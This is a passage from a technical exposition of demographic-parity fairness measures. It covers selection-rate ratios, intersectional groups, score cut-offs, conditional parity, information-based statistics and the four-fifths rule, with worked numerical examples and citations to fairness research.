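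The gap can arise even when no one intends to hide it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making models fairer often meet their targets for single attributes but leave substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes, for example, define 262,144 groups. Many of those groups would be tiny or empty, so Kearns and colleagues weight each group's departure from the overall rate by its share of the population. Their criterion requires

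π_g |p_g − p| ≤ γ

for every group g in a chosen collection, where γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the tolerance. The left-hand side equals π_g p |R_g − 1|, so it is zero exactly when the group's ratio is one or the group or the overall rate is zero. In the race and gender example, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for each combination. For a group that makes up 1% of the population and gets no favourable decisions at all, it would be only 0.005 at the same overall rate. A tolerance of 0.01 would catch the gerrymandered rule but would ignore the exclusion of the small group.

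The groups must also be limited, because no useful rule could satisfy parity for every conceivable group. The people a rule selects are themselves a group, with a selection rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues make a similar point about error rates, using the group of people a rule misclassifies. They therefore consider only groups that a fixed family of formulas can define from the protected attributes, such as all combinations of race, sex and religion.

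Finding a group that violates the criterion is closely related to predicting the rule's decisions from the protected attributes. Membership in a group helps to predict the decisions if the group's selection rate differs from the overall rate, but the combined attributes carry no information about decisions that are independent of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is as hard as a standard problem in machine learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it efficiently for every dataset, even when the groups are simply all combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

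Ordinary learning methods often work well on real data despite such results, and they can serve as search tools here. Kearns and colleagues tested this on Communities and Crime, a dataset about US communities, using 18 protected attributes. They equalised false positive rates instead of selection rates. The resulting models roughly met this criterion across a very large family of groups and still made useful predictions.

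### Scores and cut-offs

Many decision rules give each person a score, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan, and select everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. If the score, S, can take any value in a range, each exact value has a probability of zero. A ratio for each value would then be undefined, so the proof for finitely many values does not apply directly.

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, solve this by using cut-offs. A score is independent of the attribute exactly when

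P(S ≥ z | A = a) = P(S ≥ z) for every group a and every cut-off z

because the shares of people above all possible cut-offs determine the whole distribution of scores. Each cut-off defines a yes-or-no decision with its own ratio, and independence requires the ratio to be one at every cut-off where anyone qualifies. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 100 cut-offs to check, since a cut-off of 0 selects everyone.

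Comparing average scores is not enough to establish statistical independence. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the ratio of each group's average to the overall average is one, even though the distribution of scores depends on the group.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Overall rate | Group A's ratio | Group B's ratio |
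|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 2 |

At a cut-off of 0.4, group B is at a disadvantage, and at 0.6 it gets every place. Fairlearn's documentation states the full condition, which must hold at every cut-off, but it also suggests comparing average predictions as another way to think about parity in regression. In this example the averages are equal, so that comparison would reveal neither disparity.

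Groups with the same average score and the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, can still have different selection rates. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) describe equal averages, possibly with equal variances, as a weaker form of independence. If 18% of group A scored 0, 64% scored 0.5 and 18% scored 1, both groups would have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09. A cut-off of 0.4 would still select 82% of group A and 50% of group B.

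The average of a yes-or-no decision is the selection rate, which determines the whole distribution, so the decision is independent of group membership exactly when all groups have the same average. Equal averages do not guarantee independence for scores, though they can seem to because they do for decisions.

Parity at a single cut-off does not make the score independent of group either. Both groups in the table have a ratio of one at a cut-off of 0.1 but not at 0.4. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) describes a zero gap in average scores, or in selection rates at one cut-off, as necessary but insufficient for parity. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls independence of the score itself "strong demographic parity". *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) adopts the same definition but relaxes it, on the grounds that exact fairness is almost never attainable once the loss of utility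 is also taken into account.

### Why a common cut-off preserves independence

If a score S is independent of the attribute A, applying the same cut-off t to everyone satisfies parity, because P(S ≥ t | A = a) = P(S ≥ t) for every group a. The same holds for any other decision that depends only on the score, such as interviewing people whose scores fall within a certain band.

If each group a has its own cut-off t_a, the selection rate P(S ≥ t_a) can differ between groups even when the distribution of scores is the same. Suppose the scores in two groups of equal size are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A common cut-off of 0.7 selects 30% of each group. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 for group B alone reduces its rate to 20% and the overall rate to 25%, so the ratios become 1.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B.

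Separate cut-offs can also create parity when the score depends on the group. If group B's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 instead, a common cut-off of 0.7 would select 30% of group A and 12.5% of group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.56 would raise its selection rate to 30%, making the decision independent of the group.

An independent score protects people only if the final decision depends on nothing else related to the group, and a person often makes that decision. Agarwal and colleagues observe in *Fair Regression* that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or no, because these limit their autonomy, but accept tools that provide scores. A manager who considers an applicant's score together with the applicant's home district can make the decision depend on the group even though the score does not.

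### The whole distribution, the average or the tail

Matching the whole distribution of scores can require large changes to predictions. For regression, which predicts numbers such as income or risk, *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) therefore requires parity only in the upper tail, the part of the distribution above a chosen cut-off. The paper gives the example of a hospital that uses risk scores to choose patients for intensive monitoring, and may need parity among high scores but have little use for it among low ones.

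In the example with equal averages, matching the whole distribution still requires changing scores. To keep the average squared change as small as possible, we can pair people who have the same rank within their own groups and give both the average of their scores, weighted by group share. The lower half of each group then gets (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35, and the upper half gets (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. Everyone in group A starts with the same score, so chance must decide who is in the upper half. Le Nhat and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

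Their tail method averages the scores only above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and half of each group must score above it:

| Requirement | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | All 0.5 | Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0 |
| Equal tails above 0.6 | Half 0.5, half 0.65 | Half 0.2, half 0.65 | 0.011 |
| Equal distributions | Half 0.35, half 0.65 | Half 0.35, half 0.65 | 0.0225 |

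Parity in the tail requires half as much change as parity everywhere. With it, any common cut-off of 0.6 or more selects the same share of each group. But if the hospital gained capacity and lowered its cut-off to 0.4, it would monitor all of group A and only half of group B. The change to the scores also moved the groups' averages, which were equal at first, to 0.575 and 0.425. Equal distributions guarantee equal averages and equal tails, but neither of those guarantees the other.

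Le Nhat and colleagues also study a version that chooses the share of people above the cut-off so as to change predictions as little as possible. In this example, the smallest change lowers group B's scores of 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves all other scores alone, for an average squared change of 0.01. Nobody then scores above the cut-off, so the tails match because they are empty. Fixing the share in advance prevents this.

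In their experiments, lowering the cut-off, which extends parity to more of the distribution, brought the groups' scores closer together but made predictions less accurate. This held for simulated data and for three real datasets on law students' grades, crime in US communities and Californian house prices.

In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) instead require parity at a few chosen points. They note that pay transparency rules often focus on gaps at the median and quartiles, and that audits of lenders commonly compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use. One version of their method requires the share of each group below a cut-off to equal the share of the whole population below it. Another sets the shares in advance, such as 25%, 50% and 75% below three given scores. Like any fixed target, this controls the level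 of the rates as well as their equality.

In simulations with 4,000 people, matching the groups at three cut-offs reduced the differences there and left predictions less constrained elsewhere. Matching the whole distribution made the groups' predictions almost identical but could distort them substantially. When scores have finitely many possible values, parity at all of them gives full independence, so the number of points chosen determines how much of that criterion is enforced. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a poor choice of points can hide disparities in the rest of the distribution. They recommend publishing the choice and testing alternatives.

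Another option is to require the whole distributions to be close, but not necessarily identical. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2024), in *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions*, take this approach because matching averages gives too little control over the rest of the distribution, including the tails. They tested their method on predicted scores from a depression questionnaire for 107 people, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The questionnaire has cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe depression, so equal averages could leave very different shares of women and men in the severe range. Their method reduced the distance between the two genders' distributions from 19.32 to 0.79.

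*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) limits the distance between the scores of people with the same rank in two groups. The best solution keeps the average of the two scores at each rank and shrinks only the difference between them. In the example, that difference is 0.3 at every rank. With a limit of 0.1, group A's scores become 0.4 and 0.6, and group B's become 0.3 and 0.7.

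These scores are close, but a cut-off of 0.35 selects all of group A and half of group B. Limiting the distance between scores therefore does not limit the difference in selection rates. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem in *Fair Regression* by applying the tolerance to the selection rates at every possible cut-off.

### Parity overall and within departments

Independence in a whole population and independence within its parts are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a university with two departments:

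| | Group A: applied | Group A: admitted | Group B: applied | Group B: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 80 | 36 (45%) |
| Department 2 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Total | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Both groups have an admission rate of 40%, so their ratios are one and admission is independent of group. But within department 1, the ratios are 1.18 for group A and 0.89 for group B. Group B's members prefer the department that admits more people, which exactly offsets their lower admission rate in department 1.

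Suppose that department 1 admits 60% of both groups and nothing else changes. Every ratio within a department is then one. But the university admits 48 + 4 = 52 people from group B and still 40 from group A, so the overall ratios are 0.87 for group A and 1.13 for group B. The employer who selected at different rates in two districts produced a disparity in the same way.

When two departments each treat the groups equally, the gap in overall admission rates is

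p_A − p_B = (q_A − q_B)(d_1 − d_2)

where q_A and q_B are the shares of each group that apply to department 1, and d_1 and d_2 are the departments' admission rates. Here it is (0.5 − 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.12. Parity within both departments therefore leads to overall parity only if the groups apply in the same proportions or the departments admit at the same rate.

The requirement of equal rates within each department is called conditional demographic parity. If D is the department, it requires

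P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d)

for every group and every department. Each department has its own overall rate and its own set of ratios, and the same proof applies within each one.

The first set of admissions also shows that group membership can influence admission even when the two are statistically independent. Membership may affect both where people apply and how a department treats them, and the two effects can cancel out. Baer and colleagues discuss such cancellation in causal graphs and note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone constructs the variables to produce it. A university that adjusts its admissions until the overall rates match is doing something very similar. Its ratios of one would result from the adjustment and would be weak evidence of how each department treats its applicants.

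The choice of D determines which differences count as acceptable. *Classification* cautions against choosing a characteristic that is the means of discrimination. For example, an employer might demand a degree that the job does not need, knowing that fewer people in group B have one. Comparing only graduates could then give every group a ratio of one, even though the requirement had excluded many of group B's applicants.

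## What a ratio above or below one measures

The ratio R_a = p_a / p measures how far a group's selection rate is from the overall rate, whereas statistical independence either holds or fails. A ratio of 0.8 means that the group's members receive the favourable decision 20% less often than the population as a whole, but it does not show how many people the disparity affects.

### The ratio and the gap in rates

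The gap between a group's rate and the overall rate follows from the ratio:

p_a − p = p(R_a − 1)

For the employer who interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants, group B's gap is 0.3 × (0.733 − 1) = −0.08, or −8 percentage points. Group B has 200 applicants, so it received 0.08 × 200 = 16 fewer interviews than it would have at the overall rate.

Because the overall rate multiplies the right-hand side, a large ratio can go with a small gap when the decision is rare:

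| | Overall rate | Group's rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office chooses whom to investigate | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 |
| University admits students | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |

The tax office has the larger ratio, but the disparity there is one extra investigation per 100 members of the group, compared with ten extra places per 100 at the university. Because the university's overall rate is 50%, a ratio of 2 would require it to admit the entire group.

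The two measures also respond differently when all rates change together. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that multiplying everyone's health risk by the same factor leaves relative inequality unchanged, while adding the same amount to everyone's risk leaves absolute inequality unchanged. If the employer doubled both groups' selection rates, to 64% and 44%, group B's ratio would stay at 0.733 but its gap would grow to 16 points. If the employer instead added 10 points to both original rates, the gap would stay at 8 points and the ratio would rise to 0.8.

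The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, show that this can happen when the prevalence of a disease rises or falls in both populations being compared. Suppose the employer cuts back to 126 interviews, with 112 going to group A (14%) and 14 to group B (7%). The overall rate is now 12.6%. Group B's gap from the overall rate has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 5.6, but its ratio has fallen from 0.733 to 0.556. The employer could cite the smaller gap as progress, even though group B is worse off by the ratio.

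The choice between an absolute and a relative measure can affect what people believe. In the experiment in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, people saw the death rates of two populations before and after a hypothetical health programme. With only those rates, their judgements of the trend in inequality tended to agree with the absolute measure. When the two measures conflicted, people who also saw the relative measure were more likely to change their judgement than people who also saw the absolute one.

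Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, found both patterns in AI models that answer questions about images. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about photographs of 1,505 faces and counted adverse answers, such as refusing an interview to a candidate whom the question described as qualified. They compared groups with each other, but the photographs show 855 men and 650 women, so the published rates also give ratios to the overall rate:

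| | Adverse answers, women | Adverse answers, men | Gap between men and women | Men's ratio, adverse answers | Men's ratio, all other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | 0.8% | 3.5% | 2.7 points | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision, healthcare | 46.2% | 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The model with the smaller gap has the larger ratio for adverse answers. Khazaie and colleagues therefore report gaps and ratios together.

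The paper's most extreme ratio also shows how unstable ratios of rare outcomes can be. Another model, InternVL3, gave adverse answers to healthcare questions about 0.9% of the time for Black faces and 0.1% for Asian faces, a ratio of nine. But it answered only six such questions about each of 171 Asian faces, or 1,026 in total, so 0.1% is about one answer. A second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio.

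### The asymmetry between selection and rejection

A gap has the same size for either decision. Group B is 8 points below the overall rate for selection and 8 points above it for rejection. Its ratios are 0.733 and 1.114, so one is 26.7% below one and the other only 11.4% above. The same 8 points are a larger fraction of the 30% of applicants who get an interview than of the 70% who do not. In general,

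(1 − p_a) / (1 − p) − 1 = −[p / (1 − p)] (R_a − 1)

A group's ratios for a decision and for its alternative are equally far from one only when the overall rate is 50%. Otherwise, the ratio for the rarer decision is further from one. For example, Qwen2.5-VL very rarely gives adverse answers, and men's ratio is 1.50 for those answers and 0.99 for the rest.

Whether a ratio above or below one is unfavourable to a group depends on the outcome being predicted. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a low ratio is bad for a minority when a model predicts bar exam passes, and a high ratio is bad when it predicts loan defaults.

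The gap avoids the asymmetry in size, but it is not a neutral measure. *Race and Mortality Revisited* argues that both kinds of ratio and the gap tend to change with the overall rate, even when nothing about the groups has changed. In its hypothetical example, lowering the pass mark of a test reduces the gap between two groups' pass rates from 17 percentage points to 8.

To see how the measures change, suppose test scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. Group A again makes up 80% of the applicants, and the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone.

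| Group A selected | Group B selected | Overall rate | Group B's gap | Group B's ratio for selection | Group B's ratio for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 8.7% | −5.0 points | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 46.2% | −15.3 points | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 93.5% | −6.1 points | 0.93 | 1.93 |

As the cut-off falls, group B's selection ratio approaches one and its rejection ratio moves away from one. The gap grows and then shrinks. An employer who selects more people therefore looks fairer by the selection ratio and less fair by the rejection ratio, although the applicants and their scores are the same in every row.

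### Mutual information and chi-squared

A yes-or-no decision about ten groups produces 20 ratios. Two standard statistics combine them into one number.

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio:

I = Σ P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) ln R(ŷ, a), summing over every decision and group

Each applicant belongs to one combination of group and decision, and each combination has its own ratio. The average of the natural logarithm of that ratio over all applicants is I, measured in nats.

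Chi-squared uses squared distances from one:

χ² = n Σ P(Ŷ = ŷ) P(A = a) [R(ŷ, a) − 1]²

where n is the number of people. This is the same as the textbook formula, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected. The expected count for each combination is n P(Ŷ = ŷ) P(A = a), and the observed count is that number multiplied by the ratio.

For the interview example, the calculation is:

| | Ratio | Actual share of applicants | Actual share × ln R | Share under independence | 1,000 × that share × (R − 1)² |
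|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, selected | 1.067 | 0.256 | 0.0165 | 0.24 | 1.067 |
| Group A, rejected | 0.971 | 0.544 | −0.0158 | 0.56 | 0.457 |
| Group B, selected | 0.733 | 0.044 | −0.0136 | 0.06 | 4.267 |
| Group B, rejected | 1.114 | 0.156 | 0.0169 | 0.14 | 1.829 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.0040 | 1 | 7.62 |

Mutual information is about 0.0040 nats, and chi-squared is about 7.6. Both are zero when the decision and the group are independent, and positive otherwise.

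A mutual information of 0.0040 means little without a scale. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) divide mutual information by the entropy of the sensitive attribute, −Σ π_a ln π_a, which measures how uncertain a person's group is before the decision is known. Here the entropy is 0.500 nats, so learning whether an applicant got an interview removes about 0.8% of the uncertainty about their group. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues suggest dividing by the entropy of the decision instead, which gives 0.65%. They also warn that raw values for different fairness criteria are not generally comparable.

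Chi-squared grows with the number of people, even when the selection rates stay the same. With 10,000 applicants, the rates in the example would give a chi-squared of 76. The statistic is therefore useful for testing whether a disparity could be due to chance, but not for comparing disparities in datasets of different sizes. Dividing it by the number of people removes the dependence on size and gives the weighted average of (R − 1)², which is 0.0076 here. When all the ratios are close to one, mutual information is about half that average. In the example, this approximation gives 0.0038, and the exact value is 0.0040.

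Neither chi-squared nor mutual information shows which group is worse off. Both also shrink faster than the disparity does. If the employer halved the gap between the groups' selection rates to 5 percentage points and kept the overall rate at 30%, chi-squared would fall by three quarters. For both reasons, Žliobaitė advises against using mutual information to measure discrimination.

### How averaging can hide a small group

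Both statistics weight each group by its size, so a small group can fare very badly without changing them much. For example, another employer could also select 30% of all applicants while rejecting everyone from a group that makes up 1% of them.

| | Disadvantaged group's share | Its ratio for selection | Mutual information | Chi-squared divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview example | 20% | 0.733 | 0.0040 | 0.0076 |
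| Total exclusion of a small group | 1% | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0043 |

By either statistic, the employer who excludes an entire group appears to have the milder disparity. That ranking is reasonable as a measure of how much the decision depends on group membership across the whole population, but it is a poor guide to how the excluded group fares.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) objects that the criterion from Kearns and colleagues can understate a small group's disadvantage, because it multiplies the group's gap from the overall rate by its population share. In the paper's example, members of the majority have an 80% chance of a positive outcome and members of the minority have a 10% chance. If the minority is half the population, its weighted gap is 0.175 and its ratio is 0.22. If the minority is 1% of the population, the weighted gap falls to 0.007, even though the ratio also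 falls, to 0.13. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

The problem is likely to arise when groups are combinations of attributes. Monnier and colleagues trained models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which one combination of sex and body type has hundreds of times as many images as another. They report accuracy with every group weighted equally, because the ordinary average can hide poor results for rare groups. Their mutual information measure still weights groups by size, but they also compare selection rates between every pair of groups.

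Another approach is to report the worst case. Based on conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest value from all comparisons between groups. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups. Taking logarithms makes ratios of 2 and 0.5 equally far from parity. But a worst-case measure can depend entirely on one tiny group, whose rate may be extreme by chance.

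*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) proposes a compromise that limits the share of the population in groups with a disparity above a chosen level. The paper illustrates the need for this with an example of 991 groups, one with 1% of the population and the rest with 0.1% each. The largest group has ten times the weight of any other, so it tends to determine a size-weighted measure even though 99% of people are outside it.

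### Guessing a person's group from the decision

If a decision depends on group membership, learning the decision may help an observer guess the group. Calmon and colleagues prove a link between the observer's success and the size of the ratios.

Without knowing the decision, the observer does best by always naming the largest group, and is right with probability π_max, that group's share. An observer who knows the decision does best by naming the group that is most common among people who received it. The probability of being right is then

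G = Σ max_a P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a), summing over the decisions ŷ

The observer's advantage is G / π_max. By the proposition, if the advantage is greater than 1 + ε, at least one ratio differs from one by more than ε.

To prove it, suppose that no ratio is more than ε away from one. Then for every decision and group,

P(Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = R(ŷ, a) P(Ŷ = ŷ) π_a ≤ (1 + ε) P(Ŷ = ŷ) π_max

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so it is also an upper limit for the most common group. Adding up over the decisions, whose probabilities sum to one, gives G ≤ (1 + ε) π_max, so the advantage is at most 1 + ε. If the advantage is larger, some ratio must be more than ε away from one.

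The proof uses only the upper limit on the ratios, so it shows specifically that some ratio is above 1 + ε. It also works when the denominator is a fixed target, because the target probabilities of the decisions also sum to one.

Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 40% and 20%. An observer guessing a person's group from the decision should guess the first group for anyone selected and the second for anyone rejected. These guesses are right with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 without the decision. The advantage is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so at least one ratio must be 1.2 or more. The largest is the first group's selection rate divided by the overall rate, 40% / 30% = 1.333.

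The converse is false, because a ratio can be far from one when the observer has no advantage. In the interview example, group A accounts for 256 of the 300 people selected and 544 of the 700 rejected. The observer's best guess is therefore group A whether the person was selected or rejected. This guess is right 80% of the time, the same as without knowing the decision, so the advantage is exactly one, yet group B's ratio for selection is 0.733. Even if the employer gave all 300 interviews to group A, 500 of the 700 people rejected would still come from group A, so the best guess would not change, although group B's ratio would be zero.

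Calmon and colleagues suggest detecting discrimination by using standard prediction methods to guess people's group from the decisions made about them. A successful prediction is good evidence of a disparity, but an unsuccessful one is not good evidence of parity when one group is much larger than the others. With two groups, weighting them equally solves this problem. If the selection rates were 0.32 for group A and 0.22 for group B, and an applicant were equally likely to come from either group, guessing A for anyone selected and B for anyone rejected would be right with probability 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.55. Any difference between the selection rates raises the best guess's probability of being right above 0.5.

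### Žliobaitė's simulation and the case against ratios

Žliobaitė's survey recommends against ratios in general, based largely on a simulation that compared six measures: the difference between two groups' selection rates, the normalized difference, mutual information, the group-to-group ratio, extended lift and the odds ratio. The odds ratio divides one group's odds of selection, p_a / (1 − p_a), by the other's. Each simulated dataset contained 10,000 people, and Žliobaitė averaged the results over 100 runs for each combination of group shares, overall selection rate and level of discrimination.

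The normalized difference matched the simulated level of discrimination throughout. The simple difference and mutual information could be much too low. When the protected group made up 90% of the people and the selection rate was 90%, both were close to zero even when discrimination was nearly at its maximum. The group-to-group ratio and the odds ratio were very sensitive to imbalances. Extended lift was steadier but could still greatly exaggerate discrimination when the selection rate was 10% or 90%. Žliobaitė also objected that ratios are asymmetric because they run from zero to one in one direction and from one to infinity in the other.

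These results depend on how Žliobaitė's simulation defines discrimination. It first gave everyone a random score and a random group. For a discrimination level of d, it then chose a share d of the people at random and rearranged their group labels so that the favoured group held the highest scores among them. Finally, it selected the people with the highest scores overall.

In the rearranged part of the population, the gap between the groups is d_max, the largest possible at that selection rate. In the rest, it is zero on average, so the gap in the whole population is d × d_max. The normalized difference divides the gap by d_max, so it must return d, apart from random variation. Its success in the simulation follows from the design and is not independent evidence that it is the best measure.

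With a discrimination level of 10%, the design implies these values:

| Selection rate | Protected group's share | Favoured group's rate | Protected group's rate | Normalized difference | Favoured group's ratio to overall rate | Protected group's ratio to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 19% | 9% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 89.9% | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.999 |

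The survey's formula for extended lift uses the favoured group's rate, which gives 1.9 in the first row. This is an exaggeration only if 10% is the true amount of discrimination. It accurately describes the decisions, because the favoured group's members are selected nearly twice as often as people overall. The protected group's ratio in the same row is 0.9, exactly 10% below one. It is unclear which version the simulation used, because the survey's table of limits lists extended lift as zero under maximum discrimination, which fits the protected group's ratio but not the printed formula.

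### The normalized difference as a ratio

When the favoured group, A, has enough members to fill every place, the normalized difference is simply 1 − R_B. When group A is too small for that, the largest possible gap is (1 − p) / π_B. Since p_A − p = π_B (p_A − p_B), the normalized difference becomes

(p_A − p_B) / [(1 − p) / π_B] = (p_A − p) / (1 − p) = 1 − (1 − p_A) / (1 − p)

which is one minus group A's ratio for rejection. In the last row of the simulation table, the favoured group has a rejection rate of 9% against 10% overall, so its ratio is 0.9 and the normalized difference is 0.1.

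For two groups, divide each group's selection and rejection rates by the corresponding overall rates to get four ratios. The normalized difference is one minus the smallest of these ratios, whereas η-neutrality depends on the largest. Žliobaitė's advice to replace ratios with the normalized difference is therefore, in effect, advice to use the smallest ratio. This has the advantage of detecting a large disparity in either selections or rejections.

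*On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015), which introduced the measure, gives a practical reason to use it. The experiment trained a logistic regression model on Adult, a dataset of high and low incomes, without sex as an input.

| | Share with high income | Gap between men and women | Normalized difference | Women's ratio to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
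| Recorded incomes | 24.7% | 19.9 points | 0.544 | 0.456 |
| Model's predictions | 20.1% | 17.6 points | 0.596 | 0.404 |

The model predicted fewer high incomes overall, and relative to that lower rate women fared worse than in the recorded data, even though the gap was slightly smaller. The ratio and the normalized difference show this equally well.

When Žliobaitė varied the cut-off for this type of model, the normalized difference stayed fairly constant over a wide range of selection rates. This is better evidence for the measure than the simulation, because the experiment's design did not guarantee the result. But the normalized difference is not stable for every distribution of scores. In the bell-curve example, it falls from 0.57 to 0.33 and then to 0.23 as the employer lowers the cut-off. An analyst comparing two rules with different selection rates therefore cannot assume that this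 measure will remove the effect of the rates.

The normalized difference is not fully symmetric either. The printed formula divides by the largest gap that could favour group A, even when the actual gap favours group B. If the employer interviewed all 200 applicants from group B and 100 from group A, the gap would be −87.5 points and the formula would give −0.875 / 0.375 = −2.33, although the survey lists −1 as the limit. Swapping the groups' roles in the formula whenever group B has the higher selection rate corrects this.

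Later work has mostly adopted the advice without testing it. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) repeats the warning that ratios are harder to interpret than differences and notes that researchers use both. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues also cite Žliobaitė in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024). They choose differences, which always lie between −1 and 1 and are less likely to involve division by zero, but do not compare them with ratios.

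One study examined six fairness measures, all written as differences rather than ratios, across all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 people by group, true outcome and decision. The difference in selection rates treated the two groups symmetrically and was undefined only when a group was empty. But the distribution of its values changed with the groups' shares and with the share of people whose true outcome was positive. These results assume that every division is equally likely, which is not true of real decision rules. In another experiment, on the Adult dataset, the difference in selection rates was one of the two most stable of the six measures as the share of people with high incomes varied.

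## The ratio between two groups and the four-fifths rule

The overall rate p covers everyone, including the group whose ratio R_a = p_a / p an analyst wants to know. The group-to-group ratio instead compares a group with people outside it. With two groups, a and b, it is

r = p_a / p_b

For the employer who interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 22% / 32% = 0.69, while its ratio to the overall rate is 22% / 30% = 0.73. The two ratios are close here but can differ widely, and the best-known legal threshold, the four-fifths rule, applies only to the ratio between the two groups.

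### Converting one ratio into the other

Let π be the population share of group a, the group in the numerator. The overall rate is then p = π p_a + (1 − π) p_b. Dividing both sides by p_b gives

p / p_b = πr + 1 − π

Since R = p_a / p, dividing r by this expression gives the conversion:

R = r / (πr + 1 − π)

For group B, this is 0.6875 / (0.2 × 0.6875 + 0.8) = 0.733, as before. Solving for r gives the conversion in the other direction:

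r = R(1 − π) / (1 − πR)

An outsider who knows only that group B makes up 20% of applicants and 14.7% of those selected can therefore calculate both r and R.

The expression πr + 1 − π is a weighted average of r and 1, so R always lies between r and 1. R is almost equal to r when the group is very small, and close to 1 for any r when the group includes nearly everyone, because the overall rate then mostly reflects the group's own rate.

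The same two selection rates therefore give a different R when the sizes of the groups change. If the employer always selects 32% of group A and 22% of group B, the results are:

| Group B's share of applicants | Overall rate | r | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 24% | 0.69 | 0.92 |

If selection rates stayed fixed but more people from group B applied each year, R would rise towards one, and the employer could report steady progress without treating anyone differently. The ratio between the two groups, r, would not change.

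### The same threshold on two scales

A threshold of 0.8 is a much weaker requirement on R than on r. The table converts the threshold from R to r and from r to R for a disadvantaged group.

| Group's share of the population | R when r = 0.8 | r when R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.833 | 0.762 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| 80% | 0.952 | 0.444 |

In the last row, a decision rule could select members of the disadvantaged group at less than half the rate of everyone else and still have an R of 0.8.

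The two tests can disagree in ordinary cases. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 30% and 21%. The group-to-group ratio is 21 / 30 = 0.70, which fails a threshold of 0.8. The overall rate is 25.5%, so R is 21 / 25.5 = 0.82, which passes. To apply the stricter group-to-group standard to R, an analyst must convert the threshold. For groups of equal size it becomes 0.889, so an R of 0.82 also fails.

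### Which group to compare with

With more than two groups, an analyst has to choose a reference point. The main options are the group with the highest selection rate, everyone outside the group in question, and the whole population. An earlier example had three groups of 300 applicants and an overall rate of 30%:

| | Selection rate | Divided by the highest rate | Divided by the rate of everyone else | Divided by the overall rate |
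|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B | 20% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Group C | 40% | 1 | 1.60 | 1.33 |

Group A falls below 0.8 in a comparison with the best-treated group, yet it has exact parity by the other two measures.

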